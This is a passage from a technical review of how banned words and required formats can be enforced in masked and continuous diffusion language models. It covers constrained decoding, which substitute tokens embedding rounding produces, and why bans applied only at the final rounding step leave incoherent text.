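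The experiments used two families of masked models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and tested required formats rather than word bans. In one experiment, the models had to write JSON that followed a given schema. With DINGO, all four model versions succeeded every time, compared with 15% to 87% of the time without a constraint, and generation took at most 0.15 seconds longer. Masking from left to right did badly. It cut the instruction-tuned Dream model's success rate from 85% to 30%, which Suresh and colleagues attribute to its greedy choices and to outputs that stopped before the format was complete. However, Kim and colleagues measured a large loss of fluency when they used DINGO on natural-language patterns.

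### Sampling instead of maximising

DINGO always picks the most probable text, while Dang and Ermon sample a text from the conditional distribution defined by the denoiser's current predictions.

Their method first works backwards from the end of the text. For every position and state it computes β, the probability that the remaining tokens will complete the text legally. It then draws the tokens from left to right, weighting each by its own probability times the β of the state it leads to. In the "New York" example, β is 0.2 after "New", because only "Jersey" may follow, and 1 after "Old". The weights for the first word are therefore 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for "New" and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for "Old", so the program starts with "New" 64% of the time. A program that samples from left to right and merely masks "York" after "New" would do so 90% of the time:

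| Pair | No ban | Exact sampling | Left-to-right mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| New Jersey | 18% | 64.3% | 90% |
| Old York | 8% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Old Jersey | 2% | 7.1% | 2% |

The sampling is exact only if the automaton is deterministic, meaning that each text follows exactly one path through it. Otherwise, texts with several paths get extra weight. Dang and Ermon accept this inaccuracy for database queries, where a deterministic automaton would be exponentially large. The automata described above for word and phrase bans are deterministic and small.

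Working through the positions one at a time is slow on a graphics processor. On 200 function-calling problems, it took 52 seconds per sample, compared with 24 seconds for unconstrained generation. A second version repeatedly splits the text in half and processes the halves in parallel. It does more arithmetic but took 25 seconds per sample, 4% longer than unconstrained generation.

The constraints helped most when the models sampled at random. On a set of function calls based on real user requests, Dream-7B's accuracy rose from 22.3% to 69.0% with random sampling, and from 63.9% to 71.5% with greedy decoding. Many of the unconstrained samples broke the required format. The remaining errors were often valid calls with wrong values, such as setting an air conditioner's fan to high when the reference answer was medium.

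Exact sampling at each step does not make the whole generation exact. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues, 2026) proves this for masked models. Each step draws a complete valid text but keeps only some of its tokens, and the denoiser then revises its predictions for the rest. Over many steps, these revisions shift the relative probabilities of the valid texts. Thimmaiah and colleagues correct the shift by running several generations at once and reweighting them along the way.

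### Using these methods at the final rounding

Suresh et al. and Dang and Ermon tested their methods only on masked models. The methods should also work at the final rounding step of a continuous model, but this is an inference, if a well-supported one. Both algorithms need a probability for every token at every position, with the positions independent of one another. Rounding as defined by Li et al. meets this condition, and so do the final token probabilities of Plaid and of Dieleman et al.'s CDCD model.

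Kim and colleagues write that DINGO does not apply to continuous models because it filters unmasking steps, which those models do not have. This rules out using DINGO unchanged during generation, but it could still be used at the end, when the model produces token probabilities. Their own guidance method runs the summing version of the recurrence on Plaid's predictions to calculate how likely the text is to match a pattern, but at the end they still take the top token at each position separately. Running the maximising version there instead would extend the output guarantee to phrases and to words in any spelling.

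The approach doesn't even require probabilities. For nearest-embedding rounding, the program can look for the allowed text w that minimises

Σ ‖xᵢ − e(wᵢ)‖²

where xᵢ is the final vector at position i and e(wᵢ) is the embedding of the token chosen there. The recurrence is the same, except that it adds squared distances and keeps the smallest total.

The shift that Thimmaiah and colleagues describe would not occur, because rounding happens once and keeps every token. But the result would be exact only for vectors produced without the ban. If the denoiser gave "New" a probability of 99.99% and "York" 99.9%, the most probable allowed text would usually keep "New" and replace "York", because the runner-up to "York" would be more probable than the runner-up to "New".

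In models with an autoregressive decoder, such as *CoDAR*, each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, so the program can no longer keep just one beginning per state. The left-to-right phrase mask still works for these models, but it makes the greedy mistakes described above.

### Paraphrase and meaning

An automaton matches characters, so it cannot detect the same idea in other words. Suresh and colleagues name toxicity as an important constraint that no formal language captures. In the forum thread, with "online" and " online" banned, GPT-4o-mini wrote that a customer preferred "an онлайн chat", using the Russian word. A developer could add that word to the list, but xiao.lu reports that the replacement came from different languages in different runs. Sometimes a substitute is welcome, as in the recipe example on OpenAI's help page, where "pot" is banned and "saucepan"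 is acceptable.

In the Taboo study, Candussio and colleagues had models describe a target word in Italian without using a set of related words, and measured how much of the meaning still got through. When they blocked those words and their stems during generation, a small Gemma model followed the rules on 96.4% of the cards. The same model then tried to guess the targets from the descriptions. The target was among its top ten guesses for 17.0% of the descriptions, compared with 11.3% when only the instructions prohibited the words. Both rates are low, but blocking the words did not hide the concept any better than asking the model to avoid them.

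## Which word takes the place of the banned one?

Nearest-embedding rounding turns each vector into the token whose embedding is closest, so every token has a region of space around its embedding. Banning a token removes its embedding from the table but does not move any vector. The neighbouring regions expand to fill the gap, and each vector there rounds to the nearest allowed token. Vectors outside the gap round to the same token as before, because their nearest embedding is still in the table.

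Popov, Gu and colleagues (2026) draw the rounding regions for nine tokens on a square grid with coordinates −1, 0 or 1 in *Optimality of FSQ Tokens for Continuous Diffusion for Categorical Data*. The centre token's region is a square with sides of length 1. If a program bans that token, the square's diagonals divide it into four equal triangles, and each triangle joins the region of the token next to it. The four corner tokens gain nothing, because their regions touch the square only at its corners.

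In general, a substitute's region must border the banned token's region. If a vector in the banned region moves in a straight line towards its substitute's embedding, the substitute remains the nearest allowed token throughout, so the vector passes directly from the banned region into the substitute's. In two dimensions this rule leaves few candidates, but it excludes none if the embeddings have equal length and are at right angles to one another, because the midpoint between any two embeddings is then closer to both than to any third.

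Treating a token as an area rather than a point has also improved training. In *Discrete Modeling via Boundary Conditional Diffusion Processes*, Gu, Feng and colleagues (2024) calculated where each path from clean text to noise leaves the correct token's area, and rescaled the path to start at that boundary. They built on an earlier model, Difformer, and raised its BLEU score for English-to-Romanian translation from 30.08 to 33.15. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations on a scale of 0 to 100. The new score was the best among the continuous diffusion models they compared, but an autoregressive Transformer scored 34.05.

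### When context makes no difference

Suppose the final vector lies within a distance r of the banned embedding. Let D be the distance from the banned embedding to its nearest allowed neighbour, and D′ the distance to the next nearest. By the triangle inequality, the vector is at most D + r from the nearest neighbour and at least D′ − r from every other allowed embedding. The nearest neighbour is therefore certain to be the substitute if D + r < D′ − r, which means

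r < (D′ − D)/2

Inside this radius, the embedding table alone determines the substitute. A vector this close to "Paris" gets the same replacement in a travel guide as in a history essay. A developer can look up D and D′ for each banned word and so learn its default substitute before generating any text.

Outside the radius, the nearest neighbour may still replace the banned token, but the result now depends on which direction the vector lies in from the banned embedding. On the nine-token grid, the centre has four neighbours at the same distance, so D′ equals D, the radius is zero, and the direction always determines the replacement.

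For a model that rounds a probability-weighted average of embeddings, the condition depends on the model's confidence in the banned token. If that token has probability p and no embedding is further than M from its own, the average lies at most (1 − p) · M from the banned token's embedding. The embedding table alone therefore determines the replacement whenever (1 − p) · M is less than (D′ − D)/2.

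### The capital of France

In a made-up example, a table contains three city names. A model completes "The capital of France is ..." with the vector (0.9, 0.1), and the developer has banned "Paris".

| Token | Embedding | Distance from the vector | Distance from Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (banned) | (1, 0) | 0.14 | 0 |
| London | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Rome | (0.6, −0.3) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

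The program picks London and prints a grammatical but false sentence. Rome, which would also be wrong, is closer to Paris than London is, so the program would have picked it if the vector had landed exactly on Paris. But Rome is certain to be picked only when the vector is within 0.02 of Paris, and this vector is 0.14 away.

Distances can also be turned into probabilities. In the formula that Popov and colleagues use, the probability of token k given a noisy vector x is proportional to

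p_k · exp(−‖x − e_k‖² / (2σ²))

after rescaling, where σ is the width of the noise and p_k is the probability of the token before anyone looks at the vector. With equal p_k and a width of 0.2, Paris gets 83%, London 13% and Rome 5%. The ban removes Paris, and the softmax rescales the other two to add up to 100%. London's share jumps to 73%, although the vector is no closer to London than before.

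A narrower width makes the effect more extreme. The last column shows how many times more probable than London the context would have to make Rome, through p_k, to change the outcome:

| Width | London before the ban | London after the ban | Factor needed for Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 73% | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.06% | 98.2% | 55 |
| 0.05 | about 10⁻¹¹% | over 99.9999% | 8.9 million |

As the width shrinks, the substitute's probability after rescaling rises, even though its original probability falls towards zero. Context also has less influence, because a small difference in distance outweighs almost any preference based on meaning.

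A program that uses confidence to catch bad tokens should use the probabilities from before the ban. *Scaling and Distilling Text Embeddings for Better Diffusibility* marks tokens in a generated news text as uncertain when their top probability is below 0.6, and these tokens coincide with the text's grammar mistakes. Such a check would flag London at its pre-ban probability of 13% but pass it at its post-ban probability of 73%.

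### When noise picks the substitute

The vector's small miss may reflect the context, or it may be leftover noise. The pairwise analysis of decoding errors by Davis and colleagues applies to the second case, because their formula compares any two tokens, even if neither is the right one. Suppose the final vector is the banned embedding plus noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. If allowed tokens i and j lie at distances Dᵢ and Dⱼ from the banned embedding, the chance that i is nearer to the vector than j is

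Φ( (Dⱼ² − Dᵢ²) / (2σ · ‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖) )

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For Paris with σ = 0.2, Rome replaces it 55% of the time and London 45%. The noise has to fall to 0.02 before Rome's share reaches 89%.

If i and j are equally far from the banned embedding, the formula gives each a 50% chance at any noise level. In a table of equal-length embeddings at right angles, every allowed token is equally far from the banned one, so the substitute would be a random draw from all of them.

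With more than two candidates, the pairwise chances do not simply combine, because all the comparisons involve the same noise. *CANDI* (2025) distinguishes the average share of wrong tokens that lie closer to a noisy vector than the right one does from the chance that at least one wrong token is closer. The share does not depend directly on vocabulary size, but the chance depends on it strongly. If the share is 0.01%, a vocabulary of 50,000 has about five such tokens on average, and one of 1,000 usually has none.

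### What the neighbours are like

*Self-conditioned Embedding Diffusion for Text Generation* (2022) includes a table showing which neighbours replace the words in "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" as noise builds up on their 32-dimensional embeddings. "Brown" becomes "grey" and, much later, "pink". "Dog" becomes "animal", "quick" becomes "swift" and "jumps" becomes "hikes". But at the noise level where "dog" becomes "animal", "quick" becomes "Pinterest" and "fox" becomes "abduct". This is only one sentence, but it suggests that even an embedding table with many sensible neighbours contains some absurd ones.

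How sensible the substitutes are depends partly on the training loss. Cross-entropy, which CDCD uses, pushes embeddings apart, while squared error tends to draw them together. Davis and colleagues argue informally, assuming an ideal denoiser, that both effects are strongest between tokens the model confuses. Words that fit the same gap in a sentence are easy to confuse, so squared error should move possible substitutes closer to a word, and cross-entropy should move them further away. This link between training loss and substitutes is an inference, and testing it directly would require banning words and examining the replacements.

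Models trained with squared error do show clusters. RePlaid's embeddings, like Diffusion-LM's, group by part of speech, as Yang and colleagues found when they coloured each token by its most frequent one. About 90% of the variation among RePlaid's embeddings lies along seven of 16 directions. When embeddings group by part of speech, another noun will probably replace a banned noun, which keeps the grammar intact but may change the meaning. For example, "increase" and "decrease" are both verbs that occur in the same kinds of sentence, so they could easily be neighbours.

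Clustering can go too far. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* reports that more than 90% of the variation can end up in just five directions. It hypothesizes that this makes tokens harder to tell apart when the model takes few sampling steps or uses low numerical precision. By a rough calculation, if 50,000 embeddings of length 1 were spread evenly in five dimensions, a token's nearest neighbour would be about 0.09 away and the next about 0.12. The embedding table alone would then determine the substitute only if the vector being rounded were within about 0.01 of the banned embedding. A slightly larger error could change the substitute, though probably to another close neighbour.

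Sigma counters the crowding with one penalty for uneven spacing and another that pushes very close embeddings apart. The resulting models had the highest average reasoning scores in that study's comparison. Yang and colleagues, however, found that spreading the embeddings out did harm. When they added a cross-entropy loss to RePlaid's training, the embeddings' variation spread over more directions and the model's perplexity bound on test text rose from 22.1 to 26.1. A larger weight on that loss made both effects stronger. The two studies used different methods and measures, so their results do not contradict each other, but they leave open how much spreading is best.

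### Embeddings that are far apart

CDCD is at the dispersed end because Dieleman and colleagues train it with cross-entropy. Suppose its 32,000 embeddings, each of length 16, pointed in random directions in 256 dimensions. An average token would be about 22.6 from the banned one and the nearest about 19.5, but the next would be only about 0.2 further, so being nearest would mean little. By the condition above, the table alone would be guaranteed to determine the replacement only if the denoiser gave the banned token a probability of about 99.6% or more. Whenever the table did determine the replacement, the choice would have no connection to meaning.

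Real embeddings are learned, not random, but Davis and colleagues found that cross-entropy makes them resemble random ones in one respect. They trained a model with 768-dimensional embeddings of length 1 and measured how often the nearest embedding to a noisy vector is the wrong one. At almost every noise level, the error rate matched that of one-hot vectors, which are all at right angles and equally far apart. They didn't record which wrong token was nearest, so there could still be some meaningful order among the neighbours.

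A text-to-speech experiment by Popov and colleagues gives evidence that the order matters. Their models used tokens that stand for short stretches of sound and lie on an evenly spaced grid. In one model they kept the grid but shuffled the tokens' positions on it. A speech recogniser then got 15.4% of the words wrong, compared with 2.0% for the original arrangement. Even spacing did not make up for having unrelated tokens next to each other. The experiment did not ban any tokens, but a ban under the shuffled arrangement would also replace a token with an unrelated one.

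Spreading embeddings apart is still better than letting them collapse. *Empowering Diffusion Models on the Embedding Space for Text Generation* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Difformer, compared three losses on German-to-English translation. It measured collapse by the average cosine between pairs of embeddings, where 1 means that all of them point the same way. The distances in the table are calculated from these cosines, for embeddings of length 1.

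| Training loss | Average cosine | Typical distance | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising error alone | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| With rounding loss | 0.32 | 1.17 | 27.89 |
| With anchor loss | 0.03 | 1.39 | 34.48 |

The rounding loss trains the model to identify each token from an almost clean embedding. This is so easy that the loss falls to nearly zero early in training and then does little to keep the embeddings apart. Difformer's anchor loss trains the model to identify the same token from the denoiser's own, less accurate estimate, so the embeddings have to stay further apart. In the collapsed embedding table, tiny errors would determine which token replaces the banned one, but a model with a BLEU score of 0.07 produces no usable translation even without a ban.

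### Does the denoiser's second choice win?

The most natural substitute is often the token that the denoiser ranked second, since that ranking can reflect the rest of the sentence. Rounding by highest probability picks this token. Nearest-embedding rounding may pick a different one, even when its input is a noise-free average of the embeddings.

Suppose all embeddings have the same length, and the denoiser divides its probability among a banned token b and two allowed tokens u and v. Writing c for the cosine between two embeddings, u is nearer to the average than v exactly when

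p_b · (c_bu − c_bv) > (p_v − p_u) · (1 − c_uv)

The left side measures how much more similar the banned token is to u than to v, and the right side how much more probability the denoiser gives v. Suppose the denoiser gives the banned token "doctor" a probability of 95%, "physician" 4% and "lawyer" 1%, and the cosine between "physician" and "lawyer" is 0.2. The right side is then 0.024, so "lawyer" replaces "doctor" if its cosine with "doctor" exceeds that of "physician" by just over 0.025, even though "physician" is four times as probable. Cosines in the random 256-dimensional table typically vary by about 0.06, so chance alone could easily produce such a difference.

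If the embeddings are all at right angles to each other, the cosines are zero and the condition reduces to p_u > p_v. Nearest-embedding rounding then always picks the denoiser's second most probable token. So wide spacing helps if the final vector is a noise-free average of embeddings, and hurts if it is the banned embedding plus noise.

Rounding by probability avoids this comparison of distances, but the denoiser may have stopped using the context by then. Gao and colleagues define a "degenerated model" that ignores both the source text and the neighbouring words and in effect matches each noisy vector to the closest embedding. They prove that, for random embeddings, the probability that this shortcut is an optimal solution to the training task approaches 1 as the noise shrinks and the number of dimensions grows.

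They also tested whether their translation model relied on the source sentence, by replacing the partly denoised vectors with pure noise while labeling the noise level as low. BLEU collapsed over nearly half the range of noise levels, although a model that relied on the source could still have translated the sentence. At those levels, the network had evidently learned to get the answer from the vector.

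The last step takes place at low noise, so the same shortcut could affect a ban applied there. When the vector already identifies "Paris", training does little to teach the network a sensible ranking of the other tokens, because their order barely affects the loss. The second choice may then depend more on closeness to the vector than on fit with the sentence. This is an inference from Difformer's results, and the effect should be weaker in models trained with more noise, the remedy Gao and colleagues used.

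If a model has a separate decoder, the nearest token in an embedding table may not be the one the decoder would pick. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* looked up final vectors from a model called ELF-B in the embedding table of T5, an older language model from Google. Lookup by cosine agreed well with ELF-B's own decoder, but lookup by ordinary distance did not, so the nearest word can depend on how nearness is measured. Even cosine lookup disagreed with the decoder on 13% to 15% of the most frequent tokens. To predict a substitute in such a model, a developer has to mask the banned token in the decoder itself and see which token it picks instead.

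## Why can the rest of the sentence stop making sense?

Besides producing a poor substitute, a late ban can leave it among words that fit the banned word instead, as in "ground tea beans", because rounding doesn't change the surrounding words.

Suppose a model completes "She moved to ..." with "New York" 60% of the time and "Los Angeles" 40% of the time, and never with anything else. A developer bans "York" at the second position. For each position taken separately, the probabilities are:

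| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | New 60%, Los 40% | York 60%, Angeles 40% |
| Mask at each position separately | New 60%, Los 40% | Angeles 100% |
| Conditional distribution | Los 100% | Angeles 100% |

The program takes the top allowed token at each position and prints "New Angeles", which the model would never have written. Discarding every sample that contains "York" leaves the conditional distribution, which gives "Los Angeles" with certainty. To respond correctly to the ban, the program would have to change the first word from "New" to "Los", even though "New" is allowed.

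Drawing tokens at random instead of taking the top ones still produces "New Angeles" 60% of the time. DINGO, the method described earlier for finding the most probable allowed text, also picks "New Angeles". It compares whole texts, but it scores each one by multiplying the separate probabilities of its tokens, so "New Angeles" gets 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and "Los Angeles" only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

All these methods work from the first row of the table, which leaves out how the two words depend on each other. If the model chose the words independently, the row would be the same, and keeping "New" at 60% would be correct. *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two cities, with equal probabilities, to explain an error in masked diffusion models. A model that fills both positions at once chooses each word independently, so half the time it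 writes "New Angeles" or "Los York". In a continuous model, taking the top token usually hides this problem because the vectors have settled on one city by the end, but a ban exposes it again.

### The correction that rounding leaves out

Bayes' rule gives the probability that position i should have after a ban at position j. For any token u,

P(wᵢ = u | wⱼ in A) = P(wᵢ = u) · P(wⱼ in A | wᵢ = u) / P(wⱼ in A)

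where A is the allowed set. The old probability of u is multiplied by a correction factor, which compares how likely position j is to hold an allowed token when u is present with how likely it is overall. For "New" the result is 0.6 × 0 / 0.4 = 0, because "York" always follows it. For "Los" it is 0.4 × 1 / 0.4 = 1.

Rounding treats the probability of a text as a product of the probabilities at each position, so the tokens are independent and P(wⱼ in A | wᵢ = u) equals P(wⱼ in A). The correction factor is therefore 1 for every token u, and restricting position j to A doesn't change the probabilities at position i.

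The same reasoning applies when the ban covers the whole text. The correction factor for an allowed token u becomes P(no banned token | wᵢ = u) / G, where G is again the probability that an unrestricted sample contains no banned token.

The size of the missing change depends on how likely the banned token was. If it had probability q at position j, then

change in P(wᵢ = u) = q · [ P(wᵢ = u | wⱼ allowed) − P(wᵢ = u | wⱼ banned) ]

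For "New" this is 0.6 × (0 − 1) = −0.6. The difference in brackets cannot exceed 1 in size, so banning an unlikely token should barely affect the other words, while banning a nearly certain one can require a completely different sentence.

### How the banned word shapes its neighbours

Without a ban, the two words agree even though the denoiser outputs a separate set of probabilities for each position. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Flow Map Language Models*. They prove that the best possible denoiser for their continuous model outputs the probability of each token given all the noisy vectors. Discrete diffusion models often learn the same kind of per-token probabilities, but they draw several tokens from them independently. With few steps, a discrete model trained only on "new york" and "san diego" can therefore produce "new diego". A continuous model uses the probabilities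 to compute which way to move the vectors, and separate probabilities are enough for that.

In the two-city example, the calculation is short. With CDCD's noise rule, x = x0 + t · ε, and embeddings of equal length, the odds of New York against Los Angeles are

(0.6 / 0.4) · exp( [ x₁ · (e_New − e_Los) + x₂ · (e_York − e_Angeles) ] / t² )

Both vectors contribute to the odds. Because only two texts are possible, the denoiser must also give "New" exactly the same probability as "York".

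Suppose the first vector favours neither word, so its term is zero, while the second leans towards "York" and adds 3 to the exponent. The odds are then 1.5 · e³, or about 30 to 1, so the denoiser gives "New" a probability of 97% even though the first vector is neutral. Without the lean towards "York", the probability would be 60%. The next sampling step moves the first vector towards "New", which raises the odds of "New York" further, until both words are settled. Masking "York" at the end does not undo its effect on the first word.

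Positions can settle on their final tokens very early. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) recorded when each position's estimate first decoded to its final token and stopped changing, using an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. For 86% of positions, this happened on the first run of the denoiser. A puzzle with a rigid answer format probably settles sooner than open-ended prose, but a ban applied only at the last step can come long after most of the words are in place.

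By then, the probabilities are also far more lopsided than 60 to 40. Suppose the final vectors give New York 99.99% and Los Angeles 0.01%. If "Angeles" replaces "York", sampling produces "New Angeles" 99.99% of the time instead of 60%. An ideal decoder that compared whole texts could still recover "Los Angeles", the only possibility left. But it would have to rely on a probability of one in ten thousand, and training does little to make a real denoiser accurate on probabilities that small. The substitute may also be an unrelated token that happens to be close to "York" in the embedding table.

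### What the damage looks like

A mismatch between the substitute and the other words can show up in different ways. In these made-up examples, rounding changes only the banned word:

| Damage | Planned text | Text after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Broken phrase | Take it with a grain of salt. | Take it with a grain of pepper. |
| Failed agreement | The dogs were barking. | The dog were barking. |
| Inconsistent name | Maria sat down. Maria sighed. | Anna sat down. Elena sighed. |
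| False statement | Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius. | Water boils at 100 degrees Fahrenheit. |

Fixed phrases break easily because few other words fit in them. "Pepper" is a natural neighbour of "salt" and fits most recipes, but it doesn't fit the idiom "take it with a grain of salt".

Agreement fails when the substitute differs in number, gender or another grammatical feature. This is a bigger problem in languages with more agreement. In French, replacing "voiture" (car) with "camion" (lorry) in "une voiture verte" gives "une camion verte", where both the article and the adjective have the wrong gender. An embedding table that groups words by part of speech does not prevent this, since both words are nouns.

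Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs*, describe a similar failure in masked models with no banned tokens. A model trained only on "He likes apple" and "I play tennis" can learn the right probabilities at every position and still produce "I likes tennis". They attribute this to a training loss that scores each token separately, so the model never directly learns how unknown tokens should constrain one another. They also found that LLaDA, a large masked model, gave "brain" substantial probability at two nearby positions, which could lead to "brain brain". A substitute for a banned token can also repeat a neighbour if it is chosen without regard to the tokens around it.

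Banning a name can make a longer text inconsistent. Each occurrence of "Maria" has its own final vector, so when "Maria" is banned, one occurrence may round to "Anna" and another to "Elena". Even if every occurrence gets the same replacement, pronouns and family relationships may still fit the original person.

The false statement about boiling water is the hardest to notice because it is grammatical. Sampling from the conditional distribution might change "100" to "212" and keep "Fahrenheit". Rounding cannot make that change, because "100" is an allowed token and the vector at its position still rounds to it. The error may barely raise generative perplexity if the judge model assigns both units a high probability after a number.

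A wrong token can also make the correct words around it look worse. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* measured this indirectly, in an experiment that involved no bans. The study replaced the decoders of two models with a simple linear map, which changed some tokens in their news summaries, and then restored half of the changed tokens in each summary. Restoring rare words first improved a judge model's negative log-likelihood by 0.0425 per token more than restoring words at random. About half of that advantage, 0.0220, came from tokens that were identical in both versions.

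### When a swap does no harm

A swap is harmless to the rest of the sentence if the other words fit the substitute about as well as they fitted the banned word. For a banned token b and a substitute v, the condition is

P(other words | wⱼ = v) ≈ P(other words | wⱼ = b)

"Sofa" can replace "couch" in "She fell asleep on the couch" because the article, the verb and the meaning all still work. A synonym does not always fit, however. "Powerful" often means the same as "strong", but "powerful tea" is odd.

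A sentence can still make sense when the substitute has a different meaning. In "He packed a shirt, a map and a torch", replacing "map" with "compass" changes what he packed but leaves a sensible sentence. The swap causes a problem only if later text depends on the original word. For example, he might later unfold a map he never packed, or unfold a compass if the ban changes the word there too. Longer texts have more places where this can happen.

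### CoDAR's measure of the loss

*CoDAR* gives a general theory of what a program loses by decoding each position separately. Let X be the final vectors, Y the tokens, and H the entropy, which here means the average uncertainty about a token or a text. The theory scores a decoder by its expected negative log-likelihood, which is low when the decoder gives the true tokens high probability.

A decoder that may use all the vectors and model the tokens jointly can reach a score of H(Y | X). One that considers only the vector at each position can do no better than the sum of the separate uncertainties H(Yᵢ | Xᵢ). *CoDAR*'s proposition gives the difference between them:

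loss = Σ H(Yᵢ | Xᵢ) − H(Y | X)

This loss has two parts, and neither can be negative:

total correlation = Σ H(Yᵢ | X) − H(Y | X)

locality gap = Σ [ H(Yᵢ | Xᵢ) − H(Yᵢ | X) ]

Total correlation measures how much the tokens still depend on one another once all the vectors are known. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how one distribution differs from another) between the joint distribution p(y | x) and the product of the separate probabilities p(yᵢ | x). It is zero only if the tokens are independent given the vectors. The locality gap is the extra uncertainty from ignoring the vectors at other positions.

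Diffusion-LM's rounding can suffer from both the locality gap and the total correlation, because it computes each token's probability from that token's vector alone. CDCD and Sigma avoid the locality gap by taking their final probabilities from a denoiser pass that processes many positions together. They still choose each token separately, so the total correlation remains.

For the two cities, the total correlation is simply the uncertainty about which city the model will name. It is one bit for an even split and 0.97 bits at 60 to 40. Applying the same divergence to the banned case gives a very different picture. The correct answer is "Los Angeles" with certainty, while masked rounding produces it only as often as it picks "Los", so the divergence is log₂(1 / P(Los)):

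| Probability of New York | Loss without a ban | Loss when "York" is banned |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.97 bits | 1.3 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 99.99% | 0.0015 bits | 13.3 bits |

As the vectors settle, ordinary rounding becomes almost perfect, but a ban does more damage. Without a ban, the loss is an average, so the rare alternative hardly affects it. A ban removes the common case and leaves only that alternative. A model can therefore round very accurately in normal use and still produce sentences that don't make sense when a word is banned.

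Asadov and colleagues measured how strongly nearby tokens depend on one another in masked models. They revealed blocks of four tokens one at a time, in random orders, and subtracted each block's total uncertainty from the sum of its four tokens' separate uncertainties. For the base versions of Dream-Coder 7B and LLaDA 8B, this difference, called the total correlation, averaged 1.7 to 1.8 bits when the model could see the text on both sides, and 4.9 to 5.5 bits when everything after the block was also hidden. On prose, these estimates are probably somewhat low. The figures come from masked models, but they suggest that the two-city example is not unusual in how much one word reveals about the next.

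### What the token-recovery test can show

To test whether the loss matters in practice, *CoDAR* compared its autoregressive decoder with a linear classifier on vectors of different sizes. The table adds the results for small vectors to those given earlier for 768 dimensions, as the share of original tokens that each decoder recovered:

| Decoder | 64 dimensions | 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one position at a time | 15.4% | 29.7% |
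| Contextual Transformer | 84.1% | 91.5% |

These vectors come from Qwen3-Embedding, a pretrained model in which a token's vector depends on the surrounding text. The same word can therefore have many different vectors, which makes it hard for a linear classifier to recover the word. Diffusion-LM and CDCD have one fixed embedding per token, so looking up a clean embedding in their tables always returns the right token. We can therefore infer little from the low linear scores about how often those models round incorrectly.

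The comparison also cannot separate the two parts of the loss, because the Transformer receives both the other vectors, which closes the locality gap, and earlier tokens, which lets it handle total correlation. *CoDAR* did not ban any tokens either, but its test shows that context can supply most of what a decoder needs when a vector alone is ambiguous. A vector whose best match is banned is ambiguous in much the same way.

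In text generation, the linear decoder had a slightly better generative perplexity, 153 compared with 165. But its diversity score, based on the share of distinct word sequences, was 0.12 compared with 0.48, a sign of severe repetition.

Simple decoders do far better on other models with context-dependent vectors. *What Simple Readouts Miss* found that a linear map applied to each position separately reproduced 97.17% of the token choices made by ELF's own decoder and 95.74% of those made by another model, AURORA. These percentages are not directly comparable with *CoDAR*'s, because they measure agreement with the full decoder on generated vectors, whereas *CoDAR* measured recovery of the original tokens. Still, the high agreement suggests that the denoiser can put most of the relevant context into each vector before decoding begins.

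Another test in that study, more relevant to bans, kept eight vectors in each text fixed and disturbed the ones around them. At a moderate strength of disturbance, ELF's decoder changed only 1.1% to 2.4% of the tokens at the fixed positions, depending on the version. The decoder can see the whole text, but it mostly follows the vector at each position. If it behaved the same way next to a banned word, it would usually leave "New" in place.

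### Is it better to commit late?

Later research on generation without a ban supports Dieleman and colleagues' argument that fixing tokens only at the end helps a model avoid inconsistencies. In *Token Time Continuous Diffusion for Language Modeling*, Bansal and Sanghavi (2026) identify sampling several tokens in parallel as a major source of error when discrete models run in few steps. Their continuous model avoids this sampling and did better than discrete models at high speeds. Jin and colleagues likewise argue that keeping choices open reduces the risk of incompatible words. However, the Countdown result suggests that a continuous model may settle most words at the first step even if it can change any word until the end.

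The argument also assumes that the program will print the words the vectors have settled on. A ban at rounding breaks that assumption when no denoising steps remain. Continuous models coordinate all positions throughout generation but give up the chance to rule out tokens early (Yao, 2026, *Don't Commit Alone*), which is a serious loss for a ban.

Committing to tokens early can help, as a masked model shows. Suppose it has the same two-city distribution, fills one position at a time in random order, and cannot write "York". Half the time it fills the second position first, writes "Angeles", and then adds "Los". The other half of the time it starts with the first position and writes "Los" in 40% of those cases. Overall it produces "Los Angeles" 70% of the time, compared with 40% for a continuous model with restricted rounding. In the remaining 30%, it has already written "New" and has to follow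 it with a word that never comes after "New" in the distribution.

Filling the most certain positions first can help further. In the version of LLaDA that Yao used, the program fills every masked position whose top token has a probability above 0.7. With "York" banned, "Angeles" rises to 100% while "New" stays at 60%, so the program writes only "Angeles". With that word in place, the denoiser completes "Los Angeles" every time. But if New York had started at 80%, "New" would also have passed the threshold, and the program would have written "New Angeles" in a single step.

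Early commitment therefore does not guarantee a coherent sentence. It helps when the substitute is in place before the words that depend on it, because a token the model has already written influences everything it generates afterwards. That influence also makes an early mistake hard to correct, which is why Dieleman and colleagues wanted to avoid early commitment.

Sigma combines the two approaches. It generates text in blocks of 32 tokens, denoising each block as a whole, then uses the finished tokens as fixed context for the next block. If a program applies the ban at the end of every block, a substitute can still clash with the other words in its own block, but later blocks can adapt to it. For example, if "Anna" replaces "Maria" in a story, later blocks could continue with Anna as the main character. With smaller blocks, fewer words would be fixed before the ban takes effect, but fewer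 tokens would be generated in parallel.

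## Does applying the ban at every denoising step help?

Applying the ban at every step can help because the denoiser can still adjust the other words after a replacement. If "York" is banned only at rounding, "New York" may become "New Angeles", with no steps left to correct "New". If the program replaces "York" with "Angeles" 50 steps earlier, the denoiser receives a vector for "Angeles" next to one for "New" and can still revise its estimate of the first word.

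### Clamping to the nearest allowed embedding

Clamping already picks tokens before the last step, so it is easy to turn into a ban. Li and colleagues write an ordinary Diffusion-LM step as

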